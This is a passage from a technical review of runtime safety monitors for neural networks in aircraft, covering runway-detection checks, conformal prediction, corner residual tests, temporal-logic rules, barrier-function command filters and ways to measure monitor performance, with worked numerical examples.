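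Their monitor also cannot detect missed runways, because it examines only the internal values behind each runway that the detector reports. *TRIM* (2026) raises the same objection to confidence scores in object detection with laser scanners, and proposes monitoring statistics of the network's internal values over time instead.

### Looking for the features of a runway

Boxes treat every neuron as equally important. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the network has found features that belong to a runway. EASA guidance lists three things to monitor: a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation, which has received the least attention.

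The network used by Valentin's team locates the four corners of a runway in an image. It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The team breaks each description down into at most eight building blocks from a dictionary of 512. Some blocks respond to runway edges and threshold markings, and others to textures or colours peculiar to one source of images.

The training images came from four sources that show the same kind of scene in different styles. The team classes a block as content if it is active about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it is active mainly in one or two. On average, 82 per cent of the network's weight was on content blocks.

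The monitor assumes by default that the network has not found a runway. Each of about 34 selected blocks can only raise the score, so the monitor accepts an image if enough of them are active. The test compared image sections that contained the runway with sections of the same images that left out all four of its corners. The section with the runway would score higher in 96 per cent of random pairings.

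This strong result shows that the monitor can handle the easy task of detecting a missing runway. It does not show that the monitor can detect when the network misplaces a visible one. Valentin and colleagues also use the term "out-of-model-scope", but for an image in which the network has not found the expected features. An image can contain all of those features and the network can still get the runway's corners wrong. The weight on content is also a poor guide to accuracy. A second version of the network put almost the same share of its weight on content (80 per cent) as the first, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

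### Confidence scores

Many networks already produce a number that looks like a measure of their own reliability. A classifier usually converts its raw outputs *oᵢ* into confidence scores with the softmax function:

confidence in answer *i* = exp(*oᵢ*) / Σ exp(*oⱼ*)

Raw outputs of 6, 2 and 1 give the first answer a confidence of 97.6 per cent. A monitor can reject any answer whose confidence is below a chosen limit. This check takes almost no computation and needs no access to the inside of the network.

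The scores always add up to 100 per cent across the answers the network was trained to give, so "none of these" gets no share. They also depend on the size of the raw outputs. If an unusual image doubled all three outputs, the confidence would rise to 99.96 per cent, even though the image was no clearer. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth. It tended to assign the new items to one or two of the original three kinds with high confidence, much as it did with familiar ones.

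Runway detectors also make confident errors. Dario and colleagues set their detector to report a runway only when its confidence was above 0.695. On the ordinary test images, about 13 per cent of the runways it reported were still wrong by their standard. A higher threshold would remove some of these errors, but it would also discard correct detections and would never remove errors made with full confidence.

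### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline as 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, their agreement suggests that the estimate is sound. Estimates of −1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 metres show that at least some of the networks are wrong.

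Each additional network needs more memory and computing time. If one network can process 30 images a second, five sharing the same processor can process only six. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. This saves memory but not computing time. As with the three runway-alignment networks described earlier, both methods fail when every version makes the same mistake.

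Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around new estimates. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied it to two runway detectors so that a user can choose the acceptable risk. A simple version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* images that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each one, measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway.
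3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest.
4. For an acceptable risk α, take the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In flight, enlarge every predicted box by that amount.

With 999 images and a risk of 1 per cent, the margin is the 990th number. If this is 6 pixels, a box enlarged by that much on every side will contain the runway at least 99 per cent of the time. This holds however the network works, as long as the flight images come from the same distribution as the 999. The calculation in flight is a few additions.

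The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 5 per cent of approaches are hazy. The enlarged box could contain the runway in 99.7 per cent of clear images but only 85 per cent of hazy ones, and the overall figure would still be 99 per cent. Guaranteeing a risk of one in a billion, the level associated with catastrophic failures in aviation, would also require about a billion images.

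A fixed margin can't identify a bad image, since every box grows by the same amount. To use conformal prediction as a monitor, the designer can scale the margin by the network's estimated uncertainty and raise an alarm when the margin is too wide for a safe landing. This brings back the problem of confident errors, because a wrong estimate with low uncertainty gets a narrow margin. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* instead predicts violations by combining conformal prediction with a model of the aircraft's future motion and a comparison with similar past cases. The system is a proof of concept for test pilots.

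### Consistency over time and with other sources

A monitor can also test whether the change between successive answers is physically possible. The apparent width of a runway is inversely proportional to its distance, so if an aircraft 3,000 metres away approaches at 70 metres per second, the runway should look about 2.4 per cent wider after one second. If the predicted width shrinks by 20 per cent instead, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Dario and colleagues list similar checks on the position and proportions of a predicted box, and on objects that repeatedly appear and disappear.

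These checks need only a few stored outputs and some arithmetic, but they have to wait for more than one image. They also miss persistent errors. If the network has mistaken a parallel taxiway for the runway, the taxiway grows in the images at the rate expected of a runway, and each output agrees with the previous one.

Comparing the network's estimate with an independent source, such as the satellite and inertial estimates in the taxiing system described earlier, can catch that error, but the source's accuracy limits how small an error the comparison can detect. If a satellite position can be off by 5 metres, the comparison cannot reliably detect a 3-metre error in the network's estimate.

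### Testing whether the runway's corners fit together

A single image also allows a consistency check, because the runway's dimensions are known. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) designed a landing system around this idea in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, with support from A³, an Airbus company. The network finds the runway's four corners in the image, a conventional solver calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them, and a residual test checks how well the corners match that result.

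The network works on a 224 by 224 pixel section of the image containing the runway. For each runway corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and averages the grid positions using those weights. For example, in one dimension, weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 give 0.55. The average can fall between grid points, so the network can locate a corner to within a fraction of a pixel.

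The team compared this design with a standard output layer on three existing networks.

| Network | Mean error, standard layer | Mean error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models processed between 30 and 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The accuracy figures may be optimistic, because the team chose the validation images at random. Pictures of one runway are so similar that a random split tests the network on images much like those it was trained on. Dario and colleagues used the same collection of images but avoided a random split for this reason.

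The network also estimates a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, which expresses how large its error is likely to be. Training rewards honest values of σ through a penalty called the negative log-likelihood. For one coordinate with an error *e*, its standard form is:

penalty = ½(*e*/σ)² + ln σ

If the error is 4 pixels, a σ of 1 gives a penalty of 8, a σ of 4 gives 1.9 and a σ of 16 gives 2.8. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the error, so overconfidence and excessive caution both raise it. On the validation images, the typical σ was about 1 pixel and matched the real errors fairly well. Valentin and colleagues found slight overconfidence and suggest increasing every σ by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

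These σ values are reliable only for images like those in training. On an unfamiliar image, the network may output a tiny σ for a corner estimate that is far from the true position. The residual test is meant to catch such errors.

Valentin's team adapted it from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method for satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals agree on one position. The landing system does the same with corners:

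1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear from that position.
3. Subtract these coordinates from the network's predictions to get the residuals *rᵢ*.
4. Calculate *S* = Σ(*rᵢ*/σᵢ)².
5. Reject the whole set of corners if *S* exceeds the threshold.

Four corners have eight image coordinates. The solver uses them to find six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and σ is accurate, *S* follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a value *t* is e^(−*t*/2). For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is −2 ln 0.001, or about 13.8.

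### The residual test on one approach

Suppose an aircraft is 1 kilometre from the near end of a runway and 60 metres up, with its camera pointing straight along the runway. The runway is 45 metres wide and 2 kilometres long. An object 1 metre wide covers one pixel in the image at 2,000 metres, so the near end is 90 pixels wide and the far end is 30. Every σ is 1 pixel.

In this view, the two degrees of freedom have a simple meaning. The widths of the two ends must fit the known length of the runway, and the two ends must tilt by the same angle. For small errors, the calculation reduces to:

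*S* ≈ (*e*₁ − 9*e*₂)²/164 + (*t*₁ − 3*t*₂)²/20

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors in the near and far widths, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the errors in the height difference between the left and right corners at each end. The 3 is the ratio of the distances to the two ends, and the 9 is its square.

| Case | Near width | Far width | Height difference, near and far | *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
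| Ordinary small errors | 91 | 29.5 | 0.5 and −1 | 0.8 | Accept |
| Far end placed 600 metres too close | 90 | 37.5 | 0 and 0 | 28 | Reject |
| Whole runway placed 15 metres too far right | 90 | 30 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Accept |

In the second case, the near width implies that the near end is 1,000 metres away, and the far width implies that the far end is 2,400 metres away. The runway would then be 1,400 metres long instead of 2,000. No aircraft position fits both widths, so large residuals remain.

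The third case is the dangerous one. Suppose snow hides a strip along the runway's left edge and bare ground beside the right edge looks like pavement. The predicted near corners move 30 pixels to the right and the far corners 10. The runway would look exactly like this from 15 metres farther left, so the solver fits the corners perfectly but gives the wrong position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. Detecting this error requires an independent source of position.

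The test can also miss errors that don't agree perfectly. In this example, *S* reaches 13.8 only when the network places the far end about 450 metres too close. When the error is smaller, the solver compensates for most of it by changing the aircraft's estimated height and pitch, and the height estimate can be more than 5 metres too low before the alarm goes off.

Four corners are also too few to identify the faulty one. Leaving out any one corner gives six coordinates for six unknowns, so the other three normally fit perfectly. Additional points, such as runway markings, would help. Six points in total would leave six degrees of freedom, with a threshold of about 22.5 for the same false-alarm rate.

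The result depends heavily on σ. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than the network's estimates, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 120. At 30 images a second, that is a false alarm every four seconds on average instead of every 33. If σ is too large, the test misses more faults. Doubling every σ would reduce the 28 in the second case to 7, which the monitor would accept. Valentin and colleagues say that slightly overestimating the uncertainty keeps the test more sensitive, but this contradicts their formula. Their printed algorithm also reverses the final comparison, so it would reject corners that fit well, although the accompanying text describes the correct test.

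The team first calculated *S* for the validation images, and its distribution closely matched the theory. They then simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The two sets of results were clearly separate. This supports the principle, but the experiment covered one kind of artificial fault, and the team does not state a detection rate. In the example above, the same 184-metre error would give an *S* of only about 2, so the detection rate must depend on the distance, the camera and the shape of the runway.

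### Networks that keep learning in flight

All of these checks assume that the network's weights stay fixed. An adaptive network changes its weights during flight, so boxes and error estimates from before the flight can become outdated. But adaptation can keep a damaged aircraft controllable. If an elevator jams, for example, the network can learn how much extra command the other surfaces need.

Engineers on NASA's F-15 research programme monitored such networks by limiting their outputs, testing whether the learning was stable and estimating confidence. The output limit is the simplest of these methods. If the network may add no more than 5 degrees per second to the commanded roll rate, a faulty correction of 40 is cut to 5, whatever the network has learned. But a severely damaged aircraft may need a correction of 10, and the limit would stop the network from providing it.

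A stability check is meant to detect bad learning before the network's output becomes large. It uses an idea from Lyapunov analysis, which engineers use to show that a system will settle. They choose a quantity that measures how far the system is from a settled state and check that it keeps falling. If the network's learning error rises from 2 to 3, 5 and 8 instead of falling, the monitor can disconnect the network while its corrections are still small. A gust or new damage can also raise the error briefly, so the monitor must allow for short increases.

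Researchers calculated the confidence estimate by combining the results of several monitors into one number. They tried fuzzy rules (such as "if the error is large and growing, confidence is low") and Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence in which part of the weight from each source can be left unassigned. Data from an F-15 flight simulator gave the approach some support, but the researchers considered this evidence heuristic. They were still adjusting the fuzzy rules and developing a traffic-light warning for the pilot. Even a stable network can be wrong, because a faulty sensor may cause it to settle smoothly on a correction for a problem that doesn't exist.

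Successful adaptation creates a different danger, because it can hide damage from the pilot. *Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults* (Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues, 2005) examines this problem using a simulated airliner, similar to a Boeing 757, at NASA's Ames Research Center. The adaptive controller compensated for a jammed or weakened control surface so well that the aircraft handled normally. But the aircraft had less control in reserve, so a manoeuvre that needed more could surprise the pilot.

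Their monitor used an earlier method similar to the box method. Two pilots flew an undamaged aircraft through a series of rolls and pitch changes, and software grouped 30 minutes of the flight data into ranges. Each record contained the commands for roll, pitch and yaw, how fast these were changing, and three measures of the controller's response. In later flights, the monitor found the closest group and measured how far the controller's response was from the normal range for that group. A large distance meant the network was making unusually large corrections to produce an ordinary manoeuvre.

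Additional software used the pattern of these distances to identify which surface had failed and warned the pilot on a display and by voice. Spirkovska and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and the training flights covered only cruise between 28,000 and 36,000 feet. A monitor trained this way could raise false alarms during an approach, because even an undamaged aircraft needs different control inputs then.

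## Checking commands and the aircraft's path against safety limits

A monitor can also check only whether the network's command, or the path it leads to, keeps the aircraft safe, without using the camera image or the network's internal values. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that developers can then change the network without verifying the monitor again. The drawback is that this kind of monitor gives little warning.

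### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares a measurement or a command with a fixed limit. In one example from He, Schumann and Yu's *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an aircraft under automatic control must taxi at less than 5 metres per second and never roll backwards. The speed limit applies only in taxi mode, because otherwise every take-off would set off the alarm. Software can also cap a command, as it did in NASA's F-15 research programme.

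These checks need little computation and are easy to verify, but a series of acceptable commands can still lead to an accident. At 30 metres per second, a turn of half a degree per second would pass almost any limit on turn rate, yet it takes an aircraft from the middle of a 30-metre-wide runway to the edge in less than 11 seconds. A limit on position has a different weakness, because it treats an aircraft 6 metres off the centreline the same whether it is returning or moving away.

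### Rules over time

Engineers can combine several measurements and a duration in one rule by using temporal logic, a notation for statements about when conditions hold. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, use this rule for a taxiing aircraft: when the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. In symbols:

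¬H₁₀(*y* > *c* ∧ *θ* > 0)

Here *y* is the distance to the right of the centreline, *c* is the distance that counts as near the edge, and *θ* is the angle by which the nose points right of the runway's direction. H₁₀ means that the condition in brackets has held throughout the last 10 seconds, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The duration has to suit the aircraft's speed. An aircraft pointing 2 degrees to the right moves 1.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds at 5 metres per second, but 10.5 metres at 30 metres per second. The rule is therefore reasonable for slow taxiing but reacts far too late for a landing roll.

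Both studies run their rules on R2U2, a monitoring tool that typically evaluates them once or ten times a second. It can allow a heading estimate to fall outside ±10 degrees for up to 2 seconds, but raise an alarm if this happens more than three times within 20 seconds. It can also check for regular oscillations in a signal, which may mean the aircraft is weaving along the runway.

A formula can differ from the rule its author intended. For example, He and colleagues describe a formula that raises an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. As printed, the formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less, so an error of 9 degrees would set off the alarm at once.

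RTLola, the language in which Torens and colleagues wrote their checks on aircraft broadcasts, treats every signal as a stream of values. For the runway rule, distance and heading would be input streams. An equation would combine them into an output stream that is true when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outward, and a trigger would raise the alarm when that stream had been true for too long. Before flight, the software works out the order of the calculations and how many past values each stream must store, so engineers know how much memory the monitor needs. It also detects equations that have no clear result because they depend on each other's current value.

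Neither tool sets the numbers in the rules. Torens and colleagues refer to ARP6539, an aerospace guide to developing monitors for flight control, which advises designers to allow for the time needed to confirm a fault and react to it.

### Deriving the trigger threshold

Suppose an aircraft is rolling along a runway at 30 metres per second and the network has turned it 2 degrees to the right. It drifts sideways at 30 × sin 2°, or about 1.05 metres per second. The safety limit is 8 metres from the centreline, and the monitor runs ten times a second.

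| Step | Time | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: ten cycles confirm that the aircraft is past the threshold | 1.0 s | 1.05 m |
| Switching: the fallback takes control, and the nose wheel and rudder move | 0.6 s | 0.63 m |
| Recovery: the fallback turns the aircraft parallel to the runway at 2 degrees per second | 1.0 s | At most 1.05 m |
| Total | 2.6 s | About 2.7 m |

The trigger threshold follows from the total:

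threshold = safety limit − drift speed × (detection + switching + recovery)

threshold = 8 − 1.05 × 2.6 ≈ 5.3 metres

This slightly overstates the movement, because the drift slows to zero during the recovery. The real distance in the last step is about half a metre, which leaves a margin of another half metre.

That margin is too small for the following complications.

| Situation | Distance used | Threshold |
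|---|---|---|
| Steady 2-degree heading error | 2.7 m | 5.3 m |
| The measured position may be wrong by 1 metre | 3.7 m | 4.3 m |
| Wind on a wet runway adds 0.4 m/s of sideways slip | 3.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Both position error and wind | 4.8 m | 3.2 m |
| The network keeps turning right at 2 degrees per second | 6.6 m | 1.4 m |

The turn matters most because the heading error keeps growing while the monitor confirms the problem and the fallback takes over. After 1.6 seconds, the error has reached 5.2 degrees and the aircraft has moved 3 metres sideways. The fallback then takes another 2.6 seconds to straighten the aircraft, which moves a further 3.5 metres sideways in that time.

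A fixed threshold of 1.4 metres would cover this case, but it would also raise an alarm when the aircraft was rolling safely 2 metres from the centreline and parallel to it. The monitor needs a threshold that depends on heading and speed as well as position.

### Predicting the path

One way to achieve this is to simulate the recovery in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm that works as follows:

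1. Calculate where the network's command would take the aircraft by the next cycle.
2. Simulate the fallback from that point.
3. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, send the network's command.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback now.

The final state must be one the aircraft can maintain, because a simulation of a few seconds doesn't show what happens afterwards. On a runway, that could mean rolling parallel to the centreline or standing still. An aeroplane in the air could circle in clear airspace.

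If the example aircraft is 5.3 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 2 degrees, it would reach about 6.6 metres during a recovery that starts after the next cycle, so the monitor can accept a command to go straight ahead. With an error of 5 degrees at the same position, the aircraft would reach more than 10 metres, so the fallback has to act now.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance relies on such predictions. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor's radio calls had no effect. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so it would have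 hit the ground if the system had acted a few seconds later.

A single simulated path depends on exact values for position, heading and wind. A reachable set contains every state that the aircraft could be in after a given time, allowing for errors in those values. Suppose the example aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline, give or take 1 metre. Its heading error is 2 degrees, give or take half a degree, and the wind can push it either way at up to 0.4 metres per second. After drifting for 2.6 seconds, the aircraft is most likely 5.7 metres from the centreline, but it could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.4 metres away. Part of that range is beyond the 8-metre limit, so a cautious monitor would trigger.

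A monitor that allows for too wide a range of disturbances, such as unrealistically strong gusts, causes false alarms, while one that leaves out a real disturbance can miss a violation of the safety limits.

An interval observer keeps a lower and an upper bound on each part of the state during operation. In *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) designed one for a system controlled by a neural network. At each step, it calculates the lowest and highest commands the network could give for the possible inputs. It combines these with the largest expected disturbances and the latest measurements to find the next bounds. If the noise and disturbances stay within their assumed limits and the model of the system is correct, the true state always lies between the bounds.

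The system is safe if the whole interval is within the safety limits. If part of the interval is outside them, the check is inconclusive, because the state may be unsafe or the interval's bounds may be too loose.

Lan's team tested the observer on simulated cruise control for a car. The observer also detected faults that a check on the command missed. When the position reported by the car ahead was wrong by up to 5 metres, the network's command stayed within its expected range, but the measured gap between the cars fell outside its predicted range.

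Calculating the network's bounds took 6 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond step. But the simulated measurement noise never exceeded 0.001, which is 1 millimetre for a distance. Real aircraft sensors would produce much wider intervals. The observer also predicts only one step ahead, or 0.1 seconds, whereas the runway example needs 2.6 seconds of warning. It would therefore be more useful there for detecting faulty sensors than for triggering the fallback.

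### Barrier functions and command filtering

For a simple system, engineers can work out the safe states before flight instead of simulating the recovery each time. They must distinguish these from the allowed states, which only satisfy the limit now. An aircraft 7.9 metres from the centreline is within the 8-metre limit, but if it is pointing 2 degrees outward, even the quickest turn back will carry it another half metre out.

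A barrier function is a formula that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in the unsafe ones. For the example aircraft, pointing right and able to turn at up to 2 degrees per second, a suitable function is:

*h* = 8 − *y* − 860(1 − cos *θ*)

The number 860 is the radius in metres of the aircraft's tightest turn at this speed, and the last term is the sideways distance it needs to straighten out. So *h* is the distance that would remain after the quickest possible recovery. The safe set is:

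*S* = {(*y*, *θ*) : *h* ≥ 0}

The left edge needs a mirror image of this formula. When the aircraft is pointing back towards the centreline, the last term is zero.

The monitor then limits how fast *h* may fall:

(rate of change of *h*) + *αh* ≥ 0

The designer chooses the constant *α*. With *α* = 0.5 per second, *h* may fall at up to 2 metres per second when *h* is 4 metres, at up to half a metre per second when it is 1 metre, and not at all when it is zero. An aircraft that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. Engineers call such a set invariant.

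For this aircraft, the condition becomes a limit on the rate of turn to the right, *u*:

*u* ≤ 2 × (*αh* / (*v* sin *θ*) − 1) degrees per second

Here *v* is the speed, so *v* sin *θ* is the drift of 1.05 metres per second. When *h* reaches zero, the limit is −2, a full turn to the left.

Active set invariance filtering (ASIF) uses such conditions in a least-change filter like the one for the wingman. In this case, it solves:

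minimise (*u* − *u*ₙ)², subject to the condition above and −2 ≤ *u* ≤ 2

where *u*ₙ is the network's command. The table shows the result when the network commands a turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the right and the heading error is 2 degrees.

| Distance from centreline | *h* | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 1.5°/s right, unchanged |
| 5.3 m | 2.2 m | 0.1°/s right |
| 6.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.1°/s left |
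| 7.4 m | 0.1 m | 1.9°/s left |

The correction grows as the aircraft nears the limit. A larger *α* makes the filter intervene later and then turn the aircraft more sharply. With *α* = 2, the filter would not change this command even at 6.5 metres.

The formula assumes that the aircraft responds immediately. If the steering takes half a second to act, the aircraft drifts another half metre, so the designer must use a limit of 7.5 metres or less instead of 8. If several barrier functions apply, the designer must also show that there is always a command that satisfies all of them. Otherwise, the filter may have no command that keeps the aircraft clear of both the runway's edge and a stopped vehicle.

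*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists the evidence that a filter of this kind would need under US military airworthiness criteria, including limits on outside disturbances, the system's delays, and how accurately the aircraft follows commands. Even if the mathematics is exact, the filter's guarantee depends on these figures.

### Checking learned barrier functions in flight

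Finding a barrier function by hand is practical for a system with two variables but much harder for a manoeuvring aircraft, which has about a dozen. Researchers sometimes train a neural network to act as the barrier function, often together with the network that controls the system. They call this a neural certificate, because a correct one proves that the system is safe. A network trained on examples can be wrong, so someone still has to verify the certificate.

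Verifying a neural certificate before use can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tried an existing verification tool on certificates for a simulated satellite approaching another. The tool verified a network with two layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in about four minutes, but after two hours it had not finished verifying one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

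They propose instead to check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the system may soon enter. This greatly reduces the computation because the number of states grows rapidly with the number of variables. Testing 10 values of each of the satellite's six variables requires a million points, while 10 points may be enough to cover a single path at the same spacing.

In each cycle, the monitor works as follows:

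1. It calculates the states that the satellite could reach within a set time, using the limits on its thrust.
2. If none of them is unsafe, it lets the satellite continue.
3. If one is unsafe, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the certificate's boundary, where the function equals zero.
4. It checks whether the certificate meets its conditions there and in neighbouring regions within reach.
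5. If a check fails, it triggers the fallback.

The checks in the fourth step are fast because the certificate uses neurons that replace negative values with zero. As long as the same neurons are active, the network is a linear formula, and the monitor only has to solve linear inequalities.

The monitor also has to look far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time. If it runs every *ε* seconds and the fallback needs *t* seconds, it must check the next 2*ε* + *t* seconds and finish each check within *ε* seconds. In the runway example, *ε* is 0.1 and switching and recovery take 1.6 seconds, so the monitor must look 1.8 seconds ahead.

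The average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, compared with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. The monitor raised no alarms in the reported runs with the two certificates that had passed verification. For the largest certificate, which had failed verification, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. An incorrect certificate may therefore still hold along most of the path a system takes. Some of the extra alarms at 20 seconds may have been unnecessary, since a longer prediction covers many states that the satellite would never reach.

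The method is promising but far from ready for aircraft. Its calculations take 16 milliseconds on average, but some could still finish too late. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the amount of computation can increase near the certificate's boundary, where a quick answer matters most. They also acknowledge that the fallback may not have time to prevent a violation if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

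### A centreline-tracking network with healthy and faulty cameras

Safe states are also hard to calculate when a camera and a neural network are part of the control loop, because no simple formula describes the network's errors. The researchers He and Schumann estimated the safe states by simulation. In their system, a network uses images from a camera on the right wing of an unmanned aircraft to estimate the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft at a constant low speed.

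Each simulated run took about three minutes, so testing 100 starting positions with 100 headings each would have taken three weeks. A statistical tool called SYSAI reduced the number of runs:

1. It simulated some runs and recorded the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline in each.
2. It fitted a statistical model that predicted this distance for other starting positions and headings.
3. It chose new starting conditions near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs, and simulated those.
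4. It added the results to the model and repeated the process.

He and Schumann set the safety limit at 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the centreline. The monitor approximates the resulting safe region with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, and checks whether the aircraft's starting position and heading are inside it.

In an earlier experiment on the same system with a healthy camera, He and colleagues found that almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. Runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started on the right. A fixed limit on the starting distance would therefore be too strict on one side or too loose on the other.

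The network's performance also depended on the time of day. It was trained only on images taken at nine in the morning. It performed well until early afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera and the system almost stopped working.

He and Schumann turned these findings into a set of 28 rules. The table gives examples.

| What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|
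| Starting conditions | Position and heading are inside the safe region |
| Path | The aircraft does not keep heading outward near the edge |
| Network's estimates | They change over time but do not jump |
| Surroundings | The time is between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera | Brightness and blur stay within limits |
| Switching | Control does not pass back and forth too often |

The time rule is an example of a limit that does not match the evidence behind it. He and Schumann report that performance dropped after 14:00, but the rule allows the system to operate until 14:30.

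A camera fault was simulated by covering part of the image with a black square that represented dirt on the lens. Most positions of the square did little harm, but some near the horizon and close to the front wheel made the system fail. A monitor that stopped the aircraft for any spot of dirt would therefore raise many false alarms.

He and colleagues describe a more selective check. Conventional software locates the blocked parts of the image, compares them with a map of the dangerous areas, and calculates a risk value. It raises an alarm only if the value stays high. The check is off after dark because the whole image would look blocked.

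The later study also compared two networks, the more accurate of which was sensitive to dirt in certain places. When dirt appears in a dangerous area, the monitor switches to the other network, which tolerates it better. If neither network is suitable, the monitor switches to a trusted fallback.

These experiments support using simulation to choose limits, but they do not show how well the complete monitor works. All of them took place in a flight simulator, and He and Schumann report no detection or false-alarm rates. The safe region also applies only to the networks they tested, so retraining would require repeating the analysis.

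### When the network supplies the position

All these methods need a trustworthy estimate of the aircraft's state. Conventional sensors can often provide it when the network issues commands, but when the network estimates the runway's position, the monitor may have to rely on the same estimate it should be checking.

He and Schumann's rule about the runway's edge has this problem, because the distance and heading it uses come from the network. Their rule for choosing between the two networks has it too, because it depends on which side of the centreline the active network places the aircraft on. If that estimate is wrong, the rule may keep the wrong network in use. They include satellite navigation among the monitor's inputs but do not treat it as verified.

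In the runway example, a network that places the centreline 15 metres too far left would bring the aircraft to the runway's edge. It would then output zero for both distance from the centreline and heading error, so *h* would be at its maximum of 8 metres. The filter would accept commands that keep the aircraft at the edge.

The other checks fail for the same reason. A reachable set calculated from the wrong position will not contain the aircraft's true position unless it allows for an error of that size. An interval observer needs a known bound on the measurement error, and nobody can state a reliable bound for a network on unfamiliar images. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a separate monitor for failed or outdated sensor signals, but the network updates its estimate every cycle, and a wrong estimate looks normal.

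A second position source can break this circle, but the less accurate it is, the lower the trigger threshold must be. If a satellite receiver can be wrong by 5 metres, the threshold in the example falls from 5.3 metres to 0.3, which would make the monitor useless in normal operation. Slowing to 10 metres per second with the same receiver would raise the threshold to about 2.1 metres. A receiver accurate to 1 metre would allow a threshold of 4.3 metres at the original speed.

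## Setting thresholds and measuring what the monitor misses

If a monitor triggers early, it misses fewer dangerous errors but raises more false alarms. To set the threshold, a designer therefore has to measure both kinds of mistake and decide how many of each the aircraft can tolerate.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor does for the system around it. Dario and colleagues use a simplified version for single images:

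- **safety gain** = wrong answers the monitor rejects ÷ all answers
- **residual hazard** = wrong answers the monitor accepts ÷ all answers
- **availability cost** = right answers the monitor rejects ÷ all answers

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, because the monitor either catches an error or misses it.

Detection accuracy, the share of images on which the monitor decides correctly, can mislead when errors are rare. If a network is wrong on 100 of 100,000 images, a monitor that never raises an alarm has 99.9% accuracy but misses all 100 errors.

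| | Monitor that never triggers | Working monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 10 |
| Good images rejected | 0 | 999 |
| Detection accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The working monitor removes nine errors in ten, but only about 8 per cent of its alarms are justified, and its accuracy is lower than the useless monitor's.

Many researchers evaluate monitors without choosing a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that most evaluations use scores such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area is the chance that the monitor scores a random wrong answer from the network as more suspicious than a random right one. It is the same whether one answer in ten is wrong or one in a million, but in the second case nearly every alarm may be false.

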